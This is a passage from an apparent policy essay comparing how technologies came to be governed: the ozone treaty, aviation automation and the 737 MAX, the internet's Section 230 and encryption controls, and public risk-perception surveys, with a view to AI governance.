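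The theory explains Europe's position less well. Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit CFCs and much keener to limit greenhouse gases. Britons get skin cancer too, so a count of deaths avoided should have led Britain to favor limits on CFCs. Its reluctance is more consistent with the fact that ICI, the British chemical company, exported them.

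#### Producers and substitutes

Five companies made all the CFCs produced in the United States, and a few dozen made nearly all the world's supply, so governments could control CFCs by regulating a small number of producers. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from almost every business and home.

The American companies nonetheless resisted for a decade, until September 1986, when their lobbying group accepted the idea of an international limit on growth. An environmental group had sued the EPA to force it to regulate, and the companies feared American rules that would not apply to their European rivals, whereas a treaty would bind everyone. DuPont was also in a better position than most, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if customers had a reason to pay more for them.

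For many uses, replacements for CFCs became commercial only after the treaty had created a market for them, so DuPont did not have a substitute ready that would have made the treaty painless. DuPont's reversal in 1988 cannot have caused the Protocol, because it came six months later. The reversal is better evidence about the complete phase-out. DuPont gave the new science as its reason, and the timing supports that, but the company also had less to lose by agreeing because it was about to lose half its CFC market anyway.

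#### Fear of skin cancer

Public fear explains the aerosol ban better than it explains the treaty. In the 1970s shoppers changed what they bought and states passed laws, even though spray cans did not rank near the top of Americans' fears in surveys. By 1987 many people thought the ban had solved the problem, but fear still limited what politicians could say. In May 1987 newspapers reported that the Interior Secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty, and the ridicule badly damaged his side of the argument.

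The public worried about cancer, and avoided cancer deaths also made up most of the benefit in the economists' figures. Sunstein argued in a 2012 newspaper article, summarised in Physics Today's *Does Reagan’s cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012), that Reagan saw avoided cancers alone as enough reason to act. Reagan had skin cancers removed from his nose in 1985 and 1987, but we can only guess whether that influenced him.

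### The state of the ozone layer

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the results every four years. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), they have published the executive summary of the 2026 assessment, and the core report is due at the end of the year. The last full assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole.

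The ozone hole in a single year provides little evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and reports that it would have been larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 level.

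The more lasting worry is that the treaty's limits exempt ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material for making other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of this material would escape and that its use would decline, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports from the same study that use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. This implies recovery in about 2066 without the delay, much later than the 2040 given in the 2022 assessment, so the study probably measures recovery differently, and the length of the delay is the safer number to use. The parties could end the exemption, but many of these chemicals are used to make plastics and the newer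 refrigerants that replaced CFCs.

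## Aviation automation: new machines under an existing licensing system

Aircraft automation is nearly the reverse of CFCs, which got a treaty although they could not act on their own. A modern airliner can fly most of a route and land in fog while its pilots only watch, yet no government has created a separate agency or treaty for this automation. Governments made special rules for flying, mostly before automation could do much, and then brought each new machine under them.

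### Licences for aircraft and pilots

In the early 1920s almost anyone in the United States could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it. Aviation companies feared that unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots would lead to disaster, according to the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, and pressed for federal safety standards. Opponents distrusted government or wanted to leave the matter to the states, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission recounts.

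In September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing 14 people, and the Army officer Billy Mitchell publicly accused the military of criminal negligence. President Coolidge appointed a board to examine aviation, and it favoured federal safety regulation. The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents. The crash affected the Act's timing, but aviation companies also wanted rules because they believed the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without them.

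The Chicago Convention, which 52 countries signed in December 1944, extended the system across borders. Each country controls its own airspace but recognises other countries' pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if they meet international minimum standards, so an airliner that lands in ten countries needs only one airworthiness certificate. Article 8 forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over another country without that country's special permission, but it does not restrict autopilots on piloted aircraft.

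On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were flying under visual rules, which relied on pilots to see and avoid each other. President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis that February to study aviation facilities, and in May 1957 Curtis proposed an independent aviation agency. Congress did not act until military jets had hit two more airliners in the spring of 1958, according to *Air Law*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*. The Federal Aviation Act followed in August and created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This sequence fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window well, since a proposal was ready when the 1958 collisions came. The Act addressed problems in air traffic control, and automation had not caused any of the three collisions.

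### Autopilots, automatic landing and the A320

Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot near Paris in 1914, holding his hands in the air while gyroscopes kept the aircraft level. By the 1930s autopilots could hold a heading and an altitude on long flights. Regulators treated autopilots as aircraft equipment.

Automatic landing was harder to approve because a fault just above the runway leaves a pilot no time to take over. Around 1960 British regulators set a target of no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, about a tenth of the rate for human pilots at the time. In June 1965 a Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. The full Trident system ran three channels in parallel so that if one failed, the other two could override it.

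The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 with digital fly-by-wire controls. In older airliners, cables and hydraulics linked the pilot's controls to the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In an A320, the pilot moves a small sidestick, and computers calculate how far to move those surfaces. In normal operation, the computers also prevent the pilot from banking the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or stalling it by pulling the stick fully back.

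The existing rules were written for aircraft in which pilots feel changes in speed through the force on the stick, but the A320's sidestick does not provide this feedback. Regulators dealt with this by writing special conditions, which are extra requirements for one aircraft model with a novel feature that the existing standards do not cover. Special conditions have to provide the same level of safety as those standards, and the FAA publishes them for comment. The rest of the A320 had to meet the ordinary rules.

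As of March 2026, this stopgap was still in use in the United States, where fly-by-wire had reached the market only through special conditions and findings of equivalent safety, according to the FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026).

Automation also caused accidents. In April 1994 a pilot landing a China Airlines Airbus A300 at Nagoya accidentally selected the mode for abandoning the landing. The crew pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up, the aircraft stalled, and 264 people died. An FAA team reported in 1996 on how crews misunderstand their automation. The agency rewrote its autopilot rule in 2006, and in 2013 it added a requirement that designers allow for pilots' mistakes. Both changes went into the existing airworthiness code.

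### From a hazard to a software level

The manufacturer does most of the work of certification, and the regulator reviews it. For an automatic landing system, the main steps are:

1. Engineers list every way the system could fail. It might switch itself off with a warning, for example, or steer the aircraft wrongly without one.
2. They rate the worst effect of each failure on a five-class scale, from catastrophic (usually the loss of the aircraft with many deaths) to no safety effect.
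3. They show that the design keeps each failure rare enough for its class. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.
4. They develop the software to an assurance level that matches the hazard.
5. They test the system on the ground and in the air and submit the evidence. If the regulator accepts it, the design can receive a type certificate, and each aircraft built to the design then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

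The standard for airborne software that both American and European regulators accept is DO-178C. It sets these numbers of objectives for each level:

| Worst effect | Most often allowed, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | about 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
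| None | no limit | E | 0 |

The probabilities apply to equipment failures. Software does not wear out, and a programming mistake produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur, so regulators ask how carefully the company wrote and checked the program rather than how often it will fail. Every line has to trace back to a requirement. At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a program that raises the wing spoilers if the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them, this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, and two with only one of them true.

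If three computers each fail independently once in 10,000 hours, the chance of all three failing in the same hour is one in a trillion. But a bug in a program they share could stop all three at once. Airbus therefore gave the A320 two types of main flight-control computer, with different processors and separately written software.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Regulators derived the limit for catastrophic failures from the accident record of earlier airliners. They assumed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about 10% caused by failures of the aircraft's systems. New aircraft should do no worse, which allows one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

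1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The figure of 100 was a convenient guess. An aircraft with 400 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have four times the intended total risk.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log three million hours annually. One failure condition at the limit of one per billion flight hours would cause an accident about every 333 years, and 100 such conditions would cause one about every three years. Manufacturers cannot test for a rate that low before selling the aircraft, so their engineers have to calculate it, and the result depends on assumptions about which faults are independent and what the pilots will do.

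### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At steep angles, the engines made the nose rise more easily, and the force pilots needed to pull back the control column did not increase as steadily as the rules required. Boeing therefore added an automated function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

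Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only if an acceleration sensor also confirmed the manoeuvre, and could tilt the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from one sensor, a small vane that measures the aircraft's angle to the airflow, could now activate MCAS. If the pilot corrected the tail's position and the reading stayed wrong, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

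Boeing rated an unwanted activation in ordinary flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, which allowed it to rely on a single sensor. The company assumed that pilots would recognise a familiar kind of tail fault within a few seconds and switch off the motor. In simulator work in 2012, it had found that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds. Boeing also tested the activation by itself, without the alarms that a bad sensor sets off elsewhere in the cockpit.

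Most pilots had never heard of MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing wanted airlines to move crews from older 737s to the 737 MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required any.

The FAA lets authorised employees of a manufacturer approve much of the manufacturer's work on the FAA's behalf. It initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Some FAA test pilots knew about the stronger MCAS, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not. Congress encouraged still more delegation in a law that President Trump signed on 5 October 2018.

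On 29 October a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times before handing over to the first officer, who could not hold the nose up. All 189 people aboard died. The FAA told pilots how to switch off the tail motor but left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the worldwide fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

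On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The crew switched off the motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to wind the tail back by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once for each event, and pilots now receive simulator training. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

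Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it inside a manufacturer, and managers who put pressure on them face penalties. The agency cannot delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Most of the changes repair oversight, but one provision deals specifically with automation and requires manufacturers to disclose any system that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the crew. This added a duty to the existing process, and Congress created no new licence or agency for automated systems. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, but it returned part of that work to the company in September 2025.

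### Machine learning in aircraft

Neural networks do not fit the software method described above. Engineers cannot trace a network's thousands of numerical weights back to written requirements. Test coverage also means little. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can exercise every neuron, giving 100% coverage without showing that the network is safe. All three work for aerospace manufacturers, which want American and European regulators to agree on one process.

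The FAA thinks its rules can stay largely as they are. They require any system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, and the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* expects that requirement to be adequate for "learned" AI, meaning networks that finish training before they fly. But the agency lacks an accepted way to show that a network complies. It is less confident about "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and "may necessitate new regulations". The roadmap also tells staff to treat AI as a tool and to hold the designer responsible for it.

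The FAA is starting with functions that can do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so the network needs only level D. Collins submitted the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that the network met existing requirements.

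General guidance has come more slowly. The FAA's March 2026 list puts AI software in a category with "No standards or guidance in place yet". It also covers emergency landing systems that choose an airport and land the aircraft when the pilot cannot. Some "pilot-centric" rules make no sense for these systems, so the FAA decides case by case what would be equally safe. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require the agency to publish a plan for turning such decisions into stable policy where it can.

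The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance, which divides AI by the human's role: assistance at level 1, cooperation under human oversight at level 2, and advanced automation at level 3. EASA has applied the guidance to early projects through special conditions, which regulators also used for the A320. At first it will accept only neural networks that finish training before use, and it excludes software at levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

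In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and planned a second proposal for 2026 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). In June 2026 it published draft guidance on level 3, which covers operations where the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

The two regulators may converge on a joint industry standard, ED-324. In August 2025 its drafters, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development. The planned first edition covers only levels C and D. The FAA has objected that the draft concentrates on how a company develops a network and includes too little on how the finished network performs.

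EASA's November 2025 proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, so a law made specifically for AI is now producing special rules within European aviation. But the aviation authorities remain in charge. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires more kinds of aviation rule to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, without interfering with aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures, according to a recital quoted in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

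### Autonomy when a regulator is already in place

Autopilots, flight-control computers and MCAS all act without a person deciding each step, but none of them has a dedicated agency or treaty. Companies need approval before using them, as they do for seats and fuel pumps. Liability law has not changed for them either. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, victims' families sued Boeing under ordinary law. Autonomy therefore does not always lead to a separate system of governance, even after fatal crashes.

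The explanation based on institutional gaps predicts this, because an existing regulator could already refuse the new machines. A regulator that must approve equipment in advance can keep a technology out without writing a rule against it. EASA, for example, needed no new law to keep neural networks out of critical flight controls, because nobody may install equipment that it has not approved.

It may also matter that pilots stayed in the cockpit. Special rules have appeared for aircraft without a pilot on board, first in Article 8 and later in drone regulations. In 2016 the FAA let people fly small drones commercially without an airworthiness certificate, provided the drone stayed low and within sight. These rules came from the existing regulator and were lighter than those for other aircraft. They are weak evidence about autonomy, though, since a person on the ground steers most small drones.

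American carmakers certify their own vehicles and, unlike aircraft makers, don't need federal approval before selling a new model. In 2014 California began requiring special permits to test self-driving cars on its roads. Cars and aircraft differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that autonomy is more likely to prompt special rules where no regulator already has the power to refuse approval.

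## The internet: special rules that mostly removed duties

No American regulator had the power to refuse a new program or website, as regulators could refuse a new autopilot. In 1988 a program copied itself across thousands of the internet's computers with nobody directing it, but Congress did not respond by licensing software or networks. This is evidence against the idea that autonomy leads to special rules wherever there is no regulator that can block the technology.

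In the 1990s the United States wrote special rules that mostly protected internet companies from regulation. Someone working from a list of features would have predicted strict rules, because the internet also grew quickly, crossed borders, was useful to armies and became almost impossible to undo once banks and shops relied on it.

### A backbone the government gave up

The internet began as a military research project. In 1969 the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, set up Arpanet to test packet switching, which breaks a message into small units that travel separately and are reassembled on arrival. In the 1970s the agency paid for the internet protocols, a common set of rules that let separate networks exchange messages. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes an academic culture in which engineers circulated their proposals openly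 and informally as "Requests for Comments".

By 1983 Arpanet was so busy that the Defense Department moved its operational traffic to a separate network. It kept classified systems physically apart from both networks, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The military could therefore secure its own use of the technology without restricting anyone else's, which it could not do with plutonium.

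In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research, built a backbone to link regional and campus networks. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) describes its upgrade from 56,000 bits a second to 45 million by late 1991. Because the NSF paid for the backbone, it could set conditions on its use, much as the NIH did with grants for recombinant DNA, and one condition limited commercial traffic. According to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, the few commercial networks sent what traffic they could over the backbone and in 1991 set up their own exchange for the rest.

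The NSF could have turned these conditions into something like a licence. But it wanted to stop running a network, and it had already encouraged the regional networks to find commercial customers, partly to lower costs. It awarded contracts for four privately owned exchange points, where companies could pass traffic to one another, and told the regional networks to move to commercial providers by 31 October 1994. None met the deadline, but the NSF still closed the backbone on 30 April 1995, giving up a control point before most Americans had gone online.

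### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread by itself from computer to computer. It got in by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using a feature that let trusted machines connect without a password. It kept copying itself until it clogged the computers. GAO reports that it infected up to 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of those on the internet. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It apparently did no permanent damage, but GAO thought a few changes could have made it very destructive.

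The worm was fast and autonomous, and it was what Birkland calls a focusing event. Within weeks DARPA set up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, with five staff and more than 100 specialists on call. The team had "no authority" and could only make recommendations. GAO wanted a stronger body, an interagency group to set security policy for the whole internet, but even GAO did not propose requiring permission to connect a computer or release a program.

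The government prosecuted Morris under ordinary criminal law. GAO had worried that nobody had yet used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 against a virus, but a jury convicted him under it in January 1990, and he received probation and a fine.

One reason for the mild response, on Kingdon's theory, is that no advocate had a licensing proposal ready. The victims also had little reason to want one, since they would have had to comply with it. They were mostly universities and laboratories that ran their own computers, often with part-time managers who disliked the inconvenience of security measures.

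### Section 230 and the Prodigy ruling

By the 1990s the public could post messages on commercial online services, and judges had to decide who was responsible for libelous ones. In 1991 a federal court compared the service CompuServe to a newsstand, which is liable only if it knows or should know about the libel. In May 1995 a New York court compared another service, Prodigy, to a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints. Prodigy had used screening software and "board leaders" to remove offensive posts, and the court counted this as editorial control. A company could therefore lower its legal risk by removing nothing. The Cato Institute, a think tank that defends Section 230, calls this the "moderator's dilemma".

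Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote what became Section 230 partly to overturn the Prodigy ruling. Its main clause bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Another clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Cox told the House in August 1995 that he did not want "a Federal Computer Commission with an army of bureaucrats" (Congressional Research Service, *Section 230*, 2024).

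The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already oversaw telephones and broadcasting, and Congress could have had it regulate the internet too, just as the FAA took on autopilots. The House version of the bill included a disclaimer that the law gave the FCC no authority over the internet. Negotiators from the two chambers removed it, so the final law did not put the FCC in charge of the internet or clearly exclude it.

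Someone libelled in a reader's letter can sue the newspaper that prints it, but if the newspaper posts the letter only on its website, Section 230 can block the suit and leave the victim to pursue the reader. Judges soon made this protection broader than the Prodigy problem required. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, someone posted an advertisement on America Online for T-shirts celebrating the attack and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran received threatening calls and complained to the company, which took the advertisement down, but a similar one appeared. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Zeran could not sue America Online even though it knew about the posts. The ruling freed online services from the liability that a newsstand would have faced for knowingly selling libellous material.

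The exemption doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking, with a statement in the U.S. Code that Section 230 "was never intended" to protect websites that unlawfully promote prostitution.

### Reno v. ACLU

Section 230 protected companies from liability for other people's posts, but it was part of the Communications Decency Act, which also set much harsher rules for the people posting. Other provisions made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly send "indecent" material to minors over the internet or to show them "patently offensive" material. Congress was therefore less relaxed about the internet than Section 230 alone suggests.

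In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules. *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, which Teaching American History publishes in edited form, relied heavily on a comparison with broadcasting. The Court had allowed stricter rules for radio and television because the government had always regulated them, frequencies were scarce, and programmes entered the home uninvited. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that none of this was true of the internet.

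Without age checks, a person writing to a chat group of 100 people could assume that at least one was under eighteen, so a rule about minors would in practice restrict what adults said to each other. The government argued that indecent material was scaring people away from the internet and that the law would help it grow, but the Court replied that growth had been "phenomenal" without the law.

Section 230 survived because nobody had challenged it in the case. The early rules look lenient partly because judges struck down the stricter provisions Congress had passed.

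### The 1997 framework and ICANN

Five days after the ruling, the Clinton White House published its policy on electronic commerce. The policy was that governments should let the private sector lead and avoid new taxes, licences and technology-specific rules. Clinton directed the heads of federal agencies to follow these principles, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997).

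The framework used the internet's speed as an argument against regulating it, saying that business was changing so fast that rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". People who want special rules for a fast-changing technology usually draw the opposite conclusion, that governments must act early. The White House did want one early rule, a worldwide agreement to stop governments from imposing internet tariffs "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs".

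The administration supported some rules, including new copyright treaties, and warned that it would reconsider self-regulation if companies failed to protect privacy. But it wanted to hand over the last part of the internet that the government still controlled centrally.

The domain name system translates a memorable name into the numerical address of a computer. If two organisations ran competing master lists, the same name could lead to two different places, so everyone has to rely on one list, which makes it a natural control point. In the 1990s the US government controlled the list through contractors, including a group at the University of Southern California.

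In a June 1998 policy statement, the Commerce Department invited the private sector to form a non-profit corporation to run the domain name system (Federal Register, 1998). Its telecommunications agency, NTIA, emphasised that it was not proposing "a monolithic structure for Internet governance". A letter by Burr (1998), an NTIA official, records that in October the department received a submission on behalf of the new Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). The government kept a supervisory role by contract until 2016.

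The internet meets two of the three tests for a bespoke regime, because it has a dedicated body, ICANN, and Section 230 departed from ordinary liability law. It fails the remaining test because ICANN coordinates names and addresses but does not decide who may launch a website or what software they may run.

### Encryption, the part treated as a weapon

The same White House framework defended export controls on encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It called strong encryption "a double-edged sword" because it protects trade secrets but is also useful to criminals and terrorists.

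Before the 1970s, almost nobody outside government needed encryption. Then academics funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the NSF from funding such research. An NSA employee also warned an engineers' institute that a conference on cryptography would break arms export rules. After the press and Congress objected, the NSA negotiated with universities, and by Vermeer's account they reached a real consensus around 1979 on a limited security review of research.

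For the next two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions. Companies could not freely export a product above a certain strength unless it let the authorities recover the key. Strength depends on the length of the key, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key, roughly the limit for many exported products, has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 ordinary workstations. Those machines would have needed about 26 years to search the same share of 56-bit keys, and could not feasibly have found a 128-bit key. American browser makers sold 128-bit versions at home and 40-bit versions abroad.

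US limits on exporting strong encryption became very expensive once people wanted to bank and shop online. Foreign customers had no reason to buy deliberately weakened software if a local company sold a strong version. In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Vermeer cites some evidence that American firms lost customers to foreign rivals.

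The controls also failed to keep strong encryption from the people who worried the NSA most. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone could print a program in a book, carry it abroad and type it in there. Vermeer concludes that the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users could still get it. Governments may face the same problem with the files that contain a trained AI model. The weak encryption made for export also left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2015 and 2023.

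Free-speech law added to the pressure. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. It held that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The administration announced in September that it would relax the controls, and did so in January 2000. The Bernstein ruling could have influenced that decision, but the court withdrew it for a rehearing soon after the announcement, and the government might have won on appeal. Another appeals court agreed that source code was speech in April 2000, too late to have had any influence. I think the complaints from industry mattered more, because they were older and did not depend on a court ruling.

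Encryption was as useful to spies and criminals in 2000 as it had been in 1979, so dual use can explain why the controls began but not why they ended. They ended because the burden they imposed had grown and no control point worked well.

### From favour to suspicion

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, described three waves of special internet law in CircleID's *The Third Wave of Internet Exceptionalism* (2009). In the first, in the mid-1990s, when Congress passed Section 230, legislators hoped the internet would avoid the faults of older media and treated it more favourably. In the second, they treated online activity more harshly than the same activity offline. After a Texas website offered in 2005 to let customers shoot animals on a game farm by remote control, more than three dozen states banned internet hunting. In the third, legislators wrote separate rules for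 each new kind of service, such as age checks for social networks.

The indecency rules and Section 230 became law on the same day, so the waves overlap more than Goldman's account suggests. But he is right that a technology can still be seen as special while its special treatment changes direction. Cynthia Khoo, a technology lawyer writing in Policy Options in 2018, suggested that a fourth wave had begun, in which people rejected the idea that the internet deserved special treatment. She thought they were forgetting the good reasons for that treatment, including the access the internet gave to people whom older media had ignored.

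Later legislation only partly fits Khoo's description. Governments have added new duties for online services, but most of these duties are still specific to the internet.

| Law | Main duties | In force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Act on notices of illegal content; the largest platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks | Fully since February 2024 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
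| UK Online Safety Act | Assess and reduce risks from illegal content and material harmful to children | Main duties since March and July 2025 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Australia's social media age limit | Take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts | Since December 2025 | A$49.5 million |

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, fining X €120 million, partly over its paid "verified" badges. The EU law keeps an exemption for companies that host other people's content, as long as they act once they know it is illegal. None of the three laws requires a company to get permission before it launches a service. Other countries are considering age limits, and France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 for a limit of fifteen.

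The United States has changed its rules less. *Social Media* (Cho and Zhu, 2025), a briefing for Congress, still listed amending Section 230 as one option among several. Since May 2026, a 2025 law has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The same month, Leary (2026), of the Catholic University of America, testified to the Senate that platforms operate "without regard to safety" and often know that their practices exploit children. She has called Section 230 a failed experiment.

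### Whether regulators waited too long

Vermeer thinks the internet illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, and gives the domain name system as an example. Engineers might have designed it to make censorship by authoritarian governments harder, but changing it now would be difficult. The big platforms' business models are another example. Legislators in 1996 could hardly have foreseen feeds that rank posts to hold teenagers' attention, and by the time they had evidence about these feeds, billions of people were using them.

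But ignorance explains only some of the delay. Congress was already arguing about libel, pornography and children in 1995, and the harm in Zeran's complaint was easy to understand. Legislators and judges knew about these problems but decided that other things mattered more.

Control has also become easier in some ways. In 1997 the Supreme Court relied on findings that ages could not be checked effectively in e-mail or chat rooms, and that checks would be prohibitively expensive for non-commercial websites and some commercial ones. In June 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. Australia's government said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks of its age limit, although that figure does not show how many teenagers found a way back. A few companies now run the services most people use, so regulators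 can act through them in a way they could not with the scattered websites of 1997. The dilemma describes the internet's basic design well, but the services built on it less accurately.

### Deaths, money and free speech

People feared that reactors, escaped microbes and thinning ozone would kill large numbers of people, but in the mid-1990s nobody expected that of the internet. This probably explains why there was so little demand for licences. It also fits the later turn towards stricter rules, since parents in several countries have blamed platforms for their children's suicides. However, it can't explain Section 230's protection from liability, because makers of power drills are subject to ordinary liability law even though nobody expects drills to cause a catastrophe.

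Commercial promise explains the exemption better. The White House expected online commerce to reach tens of billions of dollars by about 2000, and it wanted to stop other governments from hindering it. Daily Journal's *The law that built the internet and continues to test the courts* quotes Goldman describing Section 230 as an attempt to "curb the problems online but not restrict future growth". These hopes appear in documents from the time, although politicians had reason to advertise them. Commercial promise doesn't explain the indecency rules, which internet companies opposed. Encryption companies also had a promising market for years before the government relented.

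Free-speech law almost completely explains what happened to the indecency rules and partly explains the retreat on encryption, but it did not require Section 230. The Congressional Research Service thinks the First Amendment would probably protect online services less than Section 230 does. The European Union, which has no First Amendment, also exempted hosts in 2000 from liability for unlawful content until they knew about it. Both governments wanted an exemption because they wished to help a new industry. Europe's was narrower, so American ideas about speech may explain how far Section 230 went.

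## Surveys of public fear and the demand for regulation

In the 1970s psychologists began to measure public fear by asking people to rate dozens of hazards on the same scales. The ratings are more direct evidence than falling sales of spray cans or crowded council hearings in Cambridge, and they can be used to check whether the technologies people feared most were the ones that got their own rules.

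### Dread and the unknown

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk the public accepts. He assumed that society had found roughly the right balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, and from this he concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards with the same benefit.

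Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, psychologists in Oregon, doubted that society had found the right balance between risk and benefit. *How safe is safe enough?* (1978) surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies. The members thought most of the current risks were unacceptably high, so they evidently did not believe society had found the right balance either.

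This approach is known as the psychometric method, and it has four main steps:

1. Participants put the hazards in order of risk, give the least risky a score of 10 and score the others against it. A score of 200 means twenty times as risky.
2. They rate each hazard on several characteristics, such as whether people face it voluntarily and whether it could kill many people at once.
3. They say how far society should reduce the risk, or how strictly it should regulate it.
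4. The researchers average the answers for each hazard and look for characteristics that rise and fall together.

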